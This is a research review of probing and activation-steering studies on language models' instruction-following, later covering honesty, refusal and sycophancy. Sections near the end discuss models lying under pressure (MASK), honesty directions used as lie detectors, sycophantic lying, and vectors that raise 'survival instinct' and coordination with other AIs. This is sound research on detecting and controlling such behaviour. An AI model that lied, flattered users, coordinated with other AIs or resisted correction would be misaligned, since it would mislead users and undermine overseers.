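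| Model | Probe, new tasks | Type of instruction only (own calculation) | Probe, new types of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The type-only predictor beats the probe for every model, though the calculation slightly favours it because the success rates come from all the prompts, including those in the probes' test data. The two columns also rank the models in the same order, as we would expect if the probes were mostly detecting the type.

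The probes may still contain some information about individual prompts, but pooled scores are a poor test of this. By the same calculation, only 9% to 14% of the pairs of a success and a failure in IFEval-simple come from the same instruction type, so the pooled score depends mostly on comparisons between types. For Llama-2-7B, predicting from the type alone scores 0.81, and also ranking the prompts within each type perfectly would raise this only to 0.88.

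A better test would be to train a probe on one type of instruction, such as avoiding certain words, and evaluate it on new tasks with the same type. If the probe could predict when the model would follow the instruction, differences between instruction types couldn't explain the result. Heo and colleagues report no such test.

*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong et al., 2024), a companion study, examines whether a model's uncertainty shows which answers break an instruction. Existing uncertainty estimation methods performed poorly, especially when the errors were subtle. Using the model's internal states helped somewhat, but the estimates were still inadequate in more complex scenarios.

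### New types of instruction

A general compliance detector would also have to work on instructions absent from its training data. Heo and colleagues tested this by training on four of the five instruction types and testing on the fifth. The average AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56. In the early layer, the best individual results were 0.67 for Llama-2-13B and 0.63 for Phi-3, both on instructions to include certain words.

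Each test contains only one type of instruction, so knowing the type doesn't help a probe predict compliance. The low scores are therefore consistent with probes that had learned little besides the type. Heo and colleagues suggest instead that activations represent compliance differently for each type. In that case, a probe for avoiding words might work well and still be useless for placeholders. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never tests a probe on the type it was trained on.

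Four instruction types are few to generalise from, so the experiment was repeated with more. The main text mentions 25 types, but according to the appendix the experiment used 23, leaving out two that combine several instructions. Each type had 20 tasks. Average scores at the last prompt token in the early layer were still only 0.44 to 0.57.

The results for individual categories rest on very few cases, and they are more extreme, ranging from 0.12 to 0.94. The 0.94 is for punctuation instructions, which Mistral followed only 6% of the time, or about once in 20 tasks. That score therefore depends almost entirely on where the probe ranked a single prompt.

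Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general signal using a wider range of instructions. Their nine tasks include counting characters, writing JSON, avoiding a word, expressing a sentiment and writing in a formal style. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, they trained a specialist probe on each task and a general probe on all nine together. The general probe's average accuracy was 72% on Llama, 68% on Gemma and 63% on Qwen. The specialists did somewhat better, averaging 76%, 75% and 71%, but the general probe beat the topic specialist on every model. Some specialists also worked on other tasks, such as Llama's topic probe, which was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on avoiding a word.

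Rocchetti and Ferrara also checked whether probes for different tasks depend on the same information. For each task, they trained a linear classifier, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until a new classifier was less than 55% accurate. They then tested the other tasks' probes on the edited activations. Removing the information behind the general probe made little difference to most of the task-specific probes. They conclude that models coordinate many separate skills and have no universal mechanism for following instructions. They call this experiment causal, but it changes only the data given to the probes, so it doesn't show how removing the same information while a model is writing would affect its answers.

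Some of Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes may not be measuring compliance. On Qwen, the directions that several probes used were more active on ordinary open-ended text, which had no instruction to follow, than on the instruction tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as a sign that these probes had picked up general features of language. The directions on Llama were more specific to instructions.

Probes for other properties also transfer unevenly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual recall, while a probe trained on another transferred only weakly. Asking the model to judge whether statements were true improved transfer in some cases, but harder tasks remained a problem. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) describes several linear directions related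 to uncertainty, none of which covers all of it.

### Does moving along the direction improve compliance?

Even if a probe mainly detects the type of instruction, its direction might still be useful for steering. Heo and colleagues trained a probe on all of IFEval-simple and used its weights as the steering vector. They added it to the last layer's activation at the last prompt token on every prompt, including those where the model had complied without steering. They chose steering strengths between 0.1 and 0.3 using a tenth of the data, and compared the results with steering in random directions.

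| Model | Success without steering | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

GPT-4 rated how well each answer dealt with the task, from 0 to 9, as a check on whether steering had made the answers worse. Among answers that followed the instruction, the share scoring above 7 stayed the same on Llama-2-7B and rose by two or three percentage points on the other models. In one example, the unsteered model used only one of three required words in a résumé, and the steered model used all three.

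The improvement in compliance is small. On about 500 prompts, two to six percentage points is around ten to thirty answers. Random directions lowered compliance by two to eight points, which accounts for much of the probe direction's advantage over them. Phi-3's result is also hard to interpret because its success rate without steering is 0.71 in this experiment, but the rates for the five instruction types in the paper's appendix average 0.65. That gap is twice the reported gain.

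The probe had also been trained on the prompts used to test the steering. In a footnote, Heo and colleagues say they tried training on 70% of the data and steering on the rest, with similar but slightly worse results. They give no figures for this version, although it better indicates how steering would work on new prompts.

Steering at the last layer may have limited the effect. There are no later layers to carry the change to other tokens, so changing the layer's output at the last prompt token can directly affect only the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer changes only if that first token does. Heo and colleagues chose the last layer because the results there were less sensitive to the steering strength, but it was also where the probes for Phi-3 were weakest. Most steering with difference-in-means vectors targets a middle layer.

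### What does the direction represent?

Heo and colleagues wanted to know whether their probe's direction reflects how familiar the task is, how difficult the instruction is, or how the prompt is worded. They took 20 prompts that told the model to avoid certain words, then replaced the task with one chosen for its familiarity, shortened the list of words to make the instruction easier, or had GPT-4 reword the prompt while keeping its meaning. For each kind of change, they made five versions of every prompt, averaged the activations for those versions, and subtracted the activation for the original prompt. They measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe's direction.

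In both Llama-2 models, rewording the prompt shifted the activations in a direction closer to the probe's than the other changes did. Heo and colleagues conclude that compliance depends heavily on wording, and suggest that this is why prompt engineering works. In their view, rewording a prompt can move its activation from the region where the model fails to follow the instruction to the region where it succeeds, much as steering does.

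This conclusion rests on only 20 prompts with one type of instruction, tested on two closely related models. The analysis also measures only how the activations changed, not whether the reworded prompts increased or reduced compliance. Rewording can change the meaning by accident. In the paper's own example, a list of words to include becomes a list joined by "or", which could mean that any one of them is enough. The familiarity test is also unclear, because the paper describes high perplexity as a sign that a task is familiar, when it normally means the opposite.

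A direction that mainly separates types of instruction could produce the same results. All five types in IFEval-simple share the same tasks, so changing the task should have little effect along such a direction. Shortening the list of forbidden words doesn't change the type either. But rewording the prompt changes the phrases that distinguish one type from another, such as "do not include" and "make sure to use". The similarity between rewording and the probe's direction could therefore come from how the dataset was built, even if wording had no effect on compliance.

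Tests of model behavior give better evidence that wording matters than the cosine similarities do. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues compare models' performance on "cousin prompts", which ask for similar things with small differences in wording or context. They warn that models with near-perfect IFEval scores aren't necessarily reliable when users vary how they phrase a request. This doesn't show that a single direction in the activations is responsible for these differences in performance.

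### Predicting success before the answer

Rocchetti and Ferrara dispute that models represent future compliance before they start writing. In their experiment, probe accuracy stayed near 0.5 at the tokens between the prompt and the answer, rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 once the answer had begun, and peaked at the token that marks the answer's end. They infer that models monitor compliance while writing and do little planning beforehand.

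But the answers in this experiment came from a fixed collection. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B wrote some of them, and others came from existing collections of text. Rocchetti and Ferrara ran these answers through the models they were studying and recorded the activations. Qwen2.5 0.5B, for instance, wrote none of the answers, so its activations at the end of the prompt could hardly indicate whether an answer would comply. Accuracy near 0.5 at that point is therefore expected, even if models plan their own answers. The high accuracy later on is also less surprising, because by then the probe is using activations from the text it is judging.

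*LLMs Encode Their Failures* provides a fairer test, with labels from each model's own answers to maths and programming problems. It compares linear probes, trained on activations from the last few tokens before the answer, with two simpler predictors. One uses only the length of the question, and the other only its words, with rarer words counting for more. The maths scores are averages over separate benchmarks, so a predictor can't score well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This avoids the kind of problem that makes results pooled across instruction types hard to interpret.

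For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC on maths was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words of the question. For the 7B version, the scores were 0.79 and 0.68. These results are better evidence than the IFEval-simple scores that activations can contain information about success that simple features of the prompt don't. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe scored 0.68, below the 0.73 for question length alone. On programming problems, the words of the question were already a good predictor for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, scoring 0.86 compared with the probe's 0.91.

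A probe might do well just by detecting how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, the researchers used maths competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. General difficulty was therefore much easier to read from the activations than a model's own chance of success. But for GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the activations apparently contain some information about this model's own strengths and weaknesses.

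Such predictions can be useful even when they are far from perfect. The researchers used them to decide which model should answer each question, and matched the best single model's performance on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. A developer could try something similar with instructions, such as checking an answer more carefully when the probe predicts that the model won't follow them. This would work only if the probe identified risky prompts better than a list of the instruction types the model often gets wrong.

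A model's success may be harder to predict before it answers if it reasons at length first. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its success rate on maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. The score based on the question's words also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the remaining failures may have been harder to predict. A small nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still there but no longer easy to read along a single direction. Heo and colleagues tested older chat models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and their scores may not carry over to models that have one.

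## Does adding an instruction vector make a model comply?

Heo and colleagues gained only a few percentage points by steering with a probe's direction, but vectors built from the instructions themselves can have a larger effect. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* provides the main evidence. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They tested instructions about format, length and particular words, each in two settings. In the first, the prompt contained only the request, so any compliance beyond chance had to come from the vector. In the second, the prompt also contained the written instruction, so the vector could only reinforce it.

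For format instructions, GPT-4o stripped the instructions from IFEval's prompts and then added each format instruction to each bare request. This gave about 450 examples per instruction, and the researchers removed any combination of request and instruction that appeared in the test. They chose each layer using eight held-out prompts per instruction. They rejected layers that produced text with unusually low perplexity, because text that repeats the same phrase is even more predictable than fluent text.

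### Format instructions

Without a written instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example when an answer happened to contain no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%, still well below the 60% to 90% they reached with the instruction in the prompt and no steering. Adding steering to the written instruction helped noticeably in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's gain was statistically significant.

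The average is 30%, but results vary widely between instructions. For each instruction, the table shows the number of models, out of four, in which Stolfo and colleagues found a layer where steering beat the unsteered model on the validation prompts.

| Instruction | No written instruction | With written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lower case | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | 4 | 3 |
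| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 4 | 3 |
| Quotation marks around the answer | 3 | 3 |
| JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Title in angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Several labelled sections | 0 | 3 |
| A given closing sentence | 0 | 3 |
| One of three set answers | 0 | 0 |

Steering alone worked best for properties that a model can satisfy one token at a time, such as writing in capitals or leaving out commas. On Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, it produced the right letter case more often than the written instruction did. However, there were only eight validation prompts per instruction, so a single answer could decide whether a layer counted as useful.

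Steering towards JSON was much harder. Phi-3's JSON vector promotes the right tokens, but when requests lacked the JSON instruction, adding the vector didn't make the model produce valid JSON more often at any layer. This is probably because valid JSON depends on the structure of the whole answer, and a constant push towards brackets doesn't help the model close them in the right places. Stolfo and colleagues saw a similar problem with titles, where steering sometimes produced strings of repeated angle brackets.

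This was not because Phi-3 represented the instruction poorly. In a two-dimensional plot of vectors from individual prompts, the JSON, title, no-comma and lower-case instructions each formed a distinct cluster. Of these, only the no-comma and lower-case instructions could be steered in Phi-3 without a written instruction.

The closing-sentence instruction failed for a simpler reason. Each prompt asks for a different sentence, such as "Hope you agree with me", so averaging over prompts cancels out the specific wording. The vector may still represent the general request to end with a specified sentence, which would explain why it helped three models when the prompt supplied the words.

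Results also varied by language. When prompts contained no written instruction, the researchers found a useful layer for 17 of 19 languages on Gemma 2 9B, 13 on Phi-3, nine on Gemma 2 2B and seven on Mistral. German worked on all four models, while Punjabi and Gujarati worked on none. The models may know some languages too poorly for a vector to make them write in those languages, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

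Written instructions seem to affect tokens less evenly than clamping, which uses the same target for every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompts for traits such as sycophancy changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers only the stored attention data for the tokens of the written instruction.

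### Length instructions

Stolfo and colleagues built a single vector for brevity because a separate vector for every possible word limit would be impractical. They added phrases such as "Be concise" to 50 requests, computed the difference in means, and varied the steering strength on other requests. Unsteered Phi-3 wrote 324 words when asked for a film plot with dreams, fist fights and superpowers. Its answer fell to 228 words at a strength of 5, 203 words at 10, 81 words at 20, and a single 23-word sentence at 40. A vector for verbosity made answers longer in the same way.

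The researchers then gave Phi-3 200 requests with written limits of one to five sentences. Adding the brevity vector at strength 20 significantly improved compliance for all five limits. This test is fairly easy, because anything that shortens answers helps a model stay under a maximum. However, the answers still varied in length and were not all cut to one sentence.

Exact lengths are harder to meet than a general request for brevity, because an answer can also be too short. The researchers computed a separate vector for each instruction of the form "answer using n sentences". When the prompt also stated the length, steering significantly improved compliance for four of the five values of n. With a target of four sentences, the steered answers clustered more tightly around four. The vectors may therefore carry some information about the number. Another possibility is that steering only made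 the answers shorter, which brought them closer to the target. A comparison with the general brevity vector would be needed to rule this out.

### Including and excluding words

Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each word they wanted Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B to use. For each vector, they added instructions such as "please include the word fish in your response" to 20 requests, many of them unrelated to the word. Running 20 examples takes little compute. The usual target for the projection was sometimes too weak, especially on Gemma. They suspect this is because the average included prompts on which the model ignored the instruction, so they also tried higher strengths. Steering then increased how often the models used the word, with or without a written instruction, but none of these gains was statistically significant on a test set of only 86 prompts.

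In Phi-3, repeating the procedure with instructions to exclude a word, such as "ensure the word fish does not appear in the answer", often produced vectors that had the forbidden word among the tokens they promoted most. The vector for avoiding "fish" promoted "fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "Europe" promoted "European". There were exceptions, such as the vector for avoiding "adult", which promoted "youth" and "children".

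The researchers therefore used the vector for including the word and subtracted it:

h' = h − αv_include, with α > 0.

On the validation prompts, this consistently worked better than adding the exclusion vector. On the 117 test prompts, it significantly reduced use of the forbidden word in both models when the prompt contained no instruction, and in Gemma when the prompt contained one. In one example, a user asked for the steps to document something in the business software SAP and told the model not to use the word "step". The unsteered model wrote "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

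The inclusion and exclusion vectors both seem to contain a large shared part that represents the word itself, since both instructions mention it. If the exclusion vector represented only the command to avoid the word, it would point roughly opposite to the inclusion vector, and adding one would be much like subtracting the other. The unrelated requests may make this problem worse. A model asked about tax law is unlikely to mention fish anyway, so an instruction to avoid the word has little to suppress, and its clearest effect is to introduce the word.

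Written instructions to avoid a word can also fail, but usually in a different way. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. For each prompt, Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word without the instruction. The chance of a violation followed

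p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀),

which gives about 5% when the word was very unlikely to begin with and 45% when it was almost certain. The fit describes average rates well, but individual prompts varied widely around it.

The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. So naming a word can prime a model to say it, but more often, failures happened because the instruction lowered the probability too little. Among prompts where P₀ was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from Rana's definition of a failure as an answer containing the word.

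The successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27 of the model's 28. When Rana replaced late-layer activations with those from the same prompt without the instruction, the probability of the forbidden word rose by up to 0.38 in the successes. Replacing early-layer activations had no effect. A written prohibition thus affects the output late in the network, after the model has combined the word with the "do not" before it. A fixed exclusion vector may carry over much of the word's representation but little of that suppression.

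Developers who need to exclude an exact word can also block its tokens during generation, which is more direct. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares this method with written instructions and edits to the activations by having models play the party game Taboo. Players must also avoid words from the same root, a rule that is harder to enforce with a list of blocked tokens.

### Quality of the steered answers

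Stolfo and colleagues found that, for format instructions, steering without a written instruction lowered the quality score GPT-4o gave the answers about as much as writing the instruction did. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an answer that must fit a format or a length limit often covers less. When the prompt already contained the instruction, steering lowered the score slightly further on every model except Gemma 2 2B. For word instructions, the largest average drop was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

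Steering made a few answers much worse, which these averages don't show. Phi-3, steered to write a character's story in capitals, kept repeating two sentences about her redemption, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. In another answer, steering led it to list Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 original American colonies, which reduced the score from 0.8 to 0. Both examples come from the ten largest drops, so they are not typical. The perplexity check can catch repetition but not a false list of colonies.

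IFEval's checking programs can also favour too much steering. The check for labelled sections counts the sections but doesn't test whether they contain anything, so a layer that produces empty headings could pass as a success. On word exclusion, where the researchers varied the steering strength, stronger steering steadily improved Phi-3's compliance but gradually reduced quality.

### Combining and transferring vectors

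Users often give several instructions at once. Stolfo and colleagues tested two combinations on Phi-3: format with length, and lower case with word exclusion. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, because merging several vectors into one had mostly failed in earlier work. Compliance with both instructions improved in each combination, but the gains were statistically significant only for lower case with word exclusion when the prompt had no written instructions. The instructions in these combinations don't conflict. A short answer can also have bullet points, for example. The researchers expect more problems when instructions do conflict.

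Adding vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base versions also improved compliance with format instructions, with or without a written instruction in the prompt. On the 2B model, these vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. The transferred brevity vector also shortened the 9B base model's answers, with a larger effect at higher strengths.

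The transfer suggests that the base models can already write in lower case or keep an answer short, but don't reliably do so when asked. A tuned model is usually about to comply when it reaches the end of the prompt, so its activation there gives a better vector. This explanation would agree with Ye and colleagues' finding that good steering vectors come from the moment just before a behaviour begins. It also requires tuning to leave the meaning of the directions largely unchanged. The experiments covered only pairs of models from the same family and the same size, and there is no reason to expect activations from unrelated models to share the same directions.

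### Instruction features from sparse autoencoders

A difference in means is a single vector and doesn't show which parts of an instruction it contains. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to build instruction vectors from the separate features of a sparse autoencoder. They were concerned that a vector from one fixed sentence would represent that sentence's wording and fail when someone phrased the instruction differently. So they wrote each instruction in six ways, including in Chinese, German and Japanese, and looked for features that responded to all of them.

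They ran 800 pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, and gave each feature j a score:

C_j = the share of pairs in which feature j is inactive without the instruction and active with it.

They then kept the 15 features with the highest scores and added them together:

h' = h + Σ μ_j d_j,

where d_j is the feature's decoder direction and μ_j is its average activation on prompts with the instruction. The method uses existing autoencoders, so it needs no new training.

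He et al. tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on translating into French, Chinese or English, summarising a text, and including a keyword such as "Sunday". GPT-4o-mini classified each output as following the instruction completely, merely containing words related to it, or being irrelevant. Strict accuracy counts only the first category, and loose accuracy counts the first two.

The paper reports strict accuracy above 30% across the tasks, but two of its more detailed tests, one of them on French translation, show 23% and about 25%. Loose accuracy for French was around 65% to 70%, only slightly below the accuracy from writing the instruction in the prompt. However, the loose scores are weak evidence of compliance. One output that counted as loosely following the French instruction began with "French Translation:" and then asked in English for someone to rewrite the translation. Another,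 for the keyword instruction, read "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information."

Even the strict score can count an output as a success when it changes the meaning of the source. In the paper's example of a strict success, the Chinese source says that a woman's soup seems simple but isn't as clear as Robi's, and is also inedible. The steered model's French says that she has a simple soup whose taste "hesitates", and omits that it is inedible.

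Steering with a single feature, either the top one or one that responded strongly to "translate" and "French", gave an accuracy of zero. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved noticeably at around ten, peaked at 15 and then declined. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, which no single feature can represent.

The experiment doesn't establish that the instruction contains 15 concepts, because each extra feature also makes the steering vector larger. A single feature may have failed because its average activation was too small to change the output. The selected features are also not all obviously relevant. For French translation, the 13th feature promotes French words, but the 14th promotes "here" and "below", and the 15th promotes what look like names from computer code. Fifteen features may still be a good setting for this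 method.

The choice of layer raises another doubt. On Gemma 2 2B, features from the last layer gave a loose accuracy of 0.64, those from the layer before gave 0.33, and earlier ones mostly produced repetition. Stolfo and colleagues' language vectors for the same model worked best at middle layers (15 to 19). A vector added at the last layer, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment, acts directly on the next token, so features that promote French words will make them more likely whether or not the model is translating. This is consistent with the many outputs that mentioned a French translation without including one.

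Placing the instruction after the text instead of before it raised strict accuracy from 0.14 to 0.23, and the features responded more consistently. Gemma tolerated changes in each feature's strength of up to one standard deviation in either direction, while Llama tolerated only a tenth of that.

### Keeping a story realistic

Most of these tests use instructions that the user wants the model to follow, but Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, studied a rule that the user tries to get around. In FreeInstruct, their dataset of 1,212 examples, the model has to continue a story realistically when the user introduces something supernatural. In one story, Jean is waiting to hear about a job when the user adds that a crow has flown in with a note saying "You're hired". The model should find a plausible way to carry on,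 without accepting the magic or refusing to continue. The steered model had Jean wonder who wrote the note and wait for the company's official call.

Their method, Concise-SAE, first has a language model rewrite stories to follow or break the rule. These rewrites also differ in many irrelevant ways, so the researchers append the keyword "realistic" to each story and read the activation there, where it can reflect the whole text. They then use a sparse autoencoder to find the 15 features that most consistently mark stories that follow the rule and the 15 that most consistently mark those that break it.

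The method doesn't use one strength for all 30 features. It searches for a separate coefficient for each, using Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier trials which settings are worth trying next. The search maximises

R = compliance − unnecessary refusal + quality,

with the steered model's own base model judging all three. GPT-4o judged the final results. The table gives the share of answers that stayed realistic.

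| Model | Unedited | Examples in the prompt | SAIF | Concise-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.227 | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.613 | 0.553 | 0.887 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.860 |

These gains are much larger than those for format instructions, and the models did not achieve them by refusing everything. Llama still gave a full answer to 94.6% of ordinary requests with Concise-SAE, compared with 58.0% with SAIF. Quality rose slightly on Llama and Gemma 2 9B and fell from 0.902 to 0.857 on Gemma 2 2B.

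The comparison has some weaknesses. FreeInstruct has many stories but essentially one instruction, which is to stay realistic, and Concise-SAE tunes its coefficients for that rule. The appendix also mentions an optional step in which the model rewrites its first answer for fluency. If the reported results include this step, some of the improvement may come from the rewriting. The effect of tuning also varied by model. With the same features at fixed strengths, compliance was already 0.847 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.773 on Llama, but only 0.210 on Gemma 2 2B, slightly below the unedited model.

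The choice of keyword also matters less than Zhao and colleagues claim. They write that performance collapses when an unrelated word such as "banana" replaces "realistic". That swap lowered compliance from 0.533 to 0.323 on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0.860 to 0.840 on Llama. Reading the story's last token with no added word gave 0.673 on Llama, so most of the benefit there came from adding any word.

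Unlike He and colleagues, they got their best results in the middle of the network. On Llama, compliance was 0.860 at layer 15 and 0.753 at layer 25 but, surprisingly, only 0.453 at layer 10. The feature directions for following the rule resembled one another, as did those for breaking it, but the similarity between the two groups was close to zero, so they were not opposites. Amplifying only the features for following the rule gave a compliance rate of 0.767, and suppressing only those for breaking it gave 0.789, compared with 0.860 for doing both. Similarly, in word exclusion, the vector for "don't say fish" was not the reverse of the one for "say fish".

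## Can trained behaviours such as refusal and honesty be steered?

Developers try to train honesty and the refusal of harmful requests into a model for every conversation, whereas an instruction such as "answer in JSON" applies to one prompt. Researchers steer these behaviours along the difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, or on harmful and harmless requests. They can steer unwanted traits such as sycophancy in the same way.

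Success is harder to measure than with format instructions because no short program can check whether an answer is honest. Most studies instead rely on multiple-choice questions or on a second language model that grades free text. These two methods can give different results for the same vector on the same model.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means asserting what the model believes. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

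Researchers tested Llama 2 Chat on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version they used, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Accuracy was 31.0% for the 7B model, 35.9% for the 13B model and 29.9% for the 70B model. When they instead picked the option that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to between 49.6% and 69.8%, depending on the model and the examples used to extract the direction, and the 70B model did best.

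Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the right answer and knowingly give another, which they call dishonesty. The scores don't establish this, because a model that ranks a familiar falsehood first may simply be predicting text. The probability of a sentence depends partly on how often people write it, and people often write misconceptions. The researchers also asked the models to describe how true each option was, without using activations. The 7B model's score barely changed, but the 13B and 70B models reached 50.3% and 59.2%, so much of the gap for these larger models came from how the question was asked.

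Zou and colleagues derived their fixed honesty vector for steering from general requests unrelated to TruthfulQA. They also trained adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, to imitate the effect of using a new vector for each question without the extra computation. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
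| Variant of Turner and colleagues' method | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed honesty vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New vector for each question | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Using a fixed vector, the usual meaning of steering, raised scores by three to seven points. The large improvements came from methods that adapt to the question or change the model's weights.

The same work used an honesty direction as an early lie detector. The direction identified with over 90% accuracy whether the researchers had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest. They then used it on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, which played a student deciding whether to confess a bad grade. The detector responded to lies but also to the topic of lying, such as the phrase "say that I did better" in an answer where the student considers lying and decides against it.

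*Inference-Time Intervention* also measured written answers, using the combined score for truth and informativeness. With directions found from 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, LLaMA-7B's combined score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, but its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 25.7% to 25.9%. Putting example answers in the prompt did better on both measures. With half of the questions available for finding directions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA.

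Those are among the largest effects in the early literature, but part of the gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers. Vicuna's truth score rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its informativeness, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score, fell from about 93% to 84%. The directions also came from the same benchmark as the test questions. On three other question sets, with no further tuning, LLaMA-7B gained between 1.5 and 4.7 points, which suggests that the directions also help with other factual questions, but much less.

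*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes lies from mistakes, which TruthfulQA cannot do, by establishing what a model believes and then checking whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. No model in its main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more factually accurate but not reliably more honest.

Steering has done fairly well on this stricter test. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering over many layers, with its strength following a bell curve. This beat no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On two of the models, they also compared ways of distributing the same total strength across the layers, and the bell curve beat equal and random distributions. In *Activation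 Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most steering studies use, from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts stated in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

MASK uses the prompt to pressure the model to lie, so a vector that made the model less obedient would also raise the score. These results alone don't show that the vectors act on honesty.

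Honesty vectors can also help a second model judge answers. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), the judge receives the original answer and another from the same model steered towards honesty. This raised its AUROC for spotting dishonest answers from 0.846 to 0.911. Using a written request for honesty to produce the second answer gave 0.876, while sampling another answer without either method lowered the score to 0.778, so the second answer helped only if it was more honest than the first. This use is less demanding than steering a model for users, because nobody has to rely on the steered answer.

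### Sycophancy and related traits

A general truth direction may miss sycophantic lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes for truth worked across most domains, including logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lying. Post-training moved sycophantic lying further from other kinds of lying in the activations. They suggest that this helps explain why chat models are sycophantic. If they are right, steering with an honesty vector won't necessarily make a model less sycophantic.

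Panickssery and colleagues built a separate sycophancy vector for Llama 2 Chat from 1,000 multiple-choice questions about politics and other matters of opinion. They built vectors for six other behaviours in the same way, including myopic reward (a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later) and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or change). The table shows their results for the 7B model, with each vector subtracted, left out and added at the same layer and strength. The multiple-choice figure is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed it, from 0 to 10.

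| Behaviour | Choice: subtracted | Choice: none | Choice: added | Open: subtracted | Open: none | Open: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
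| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

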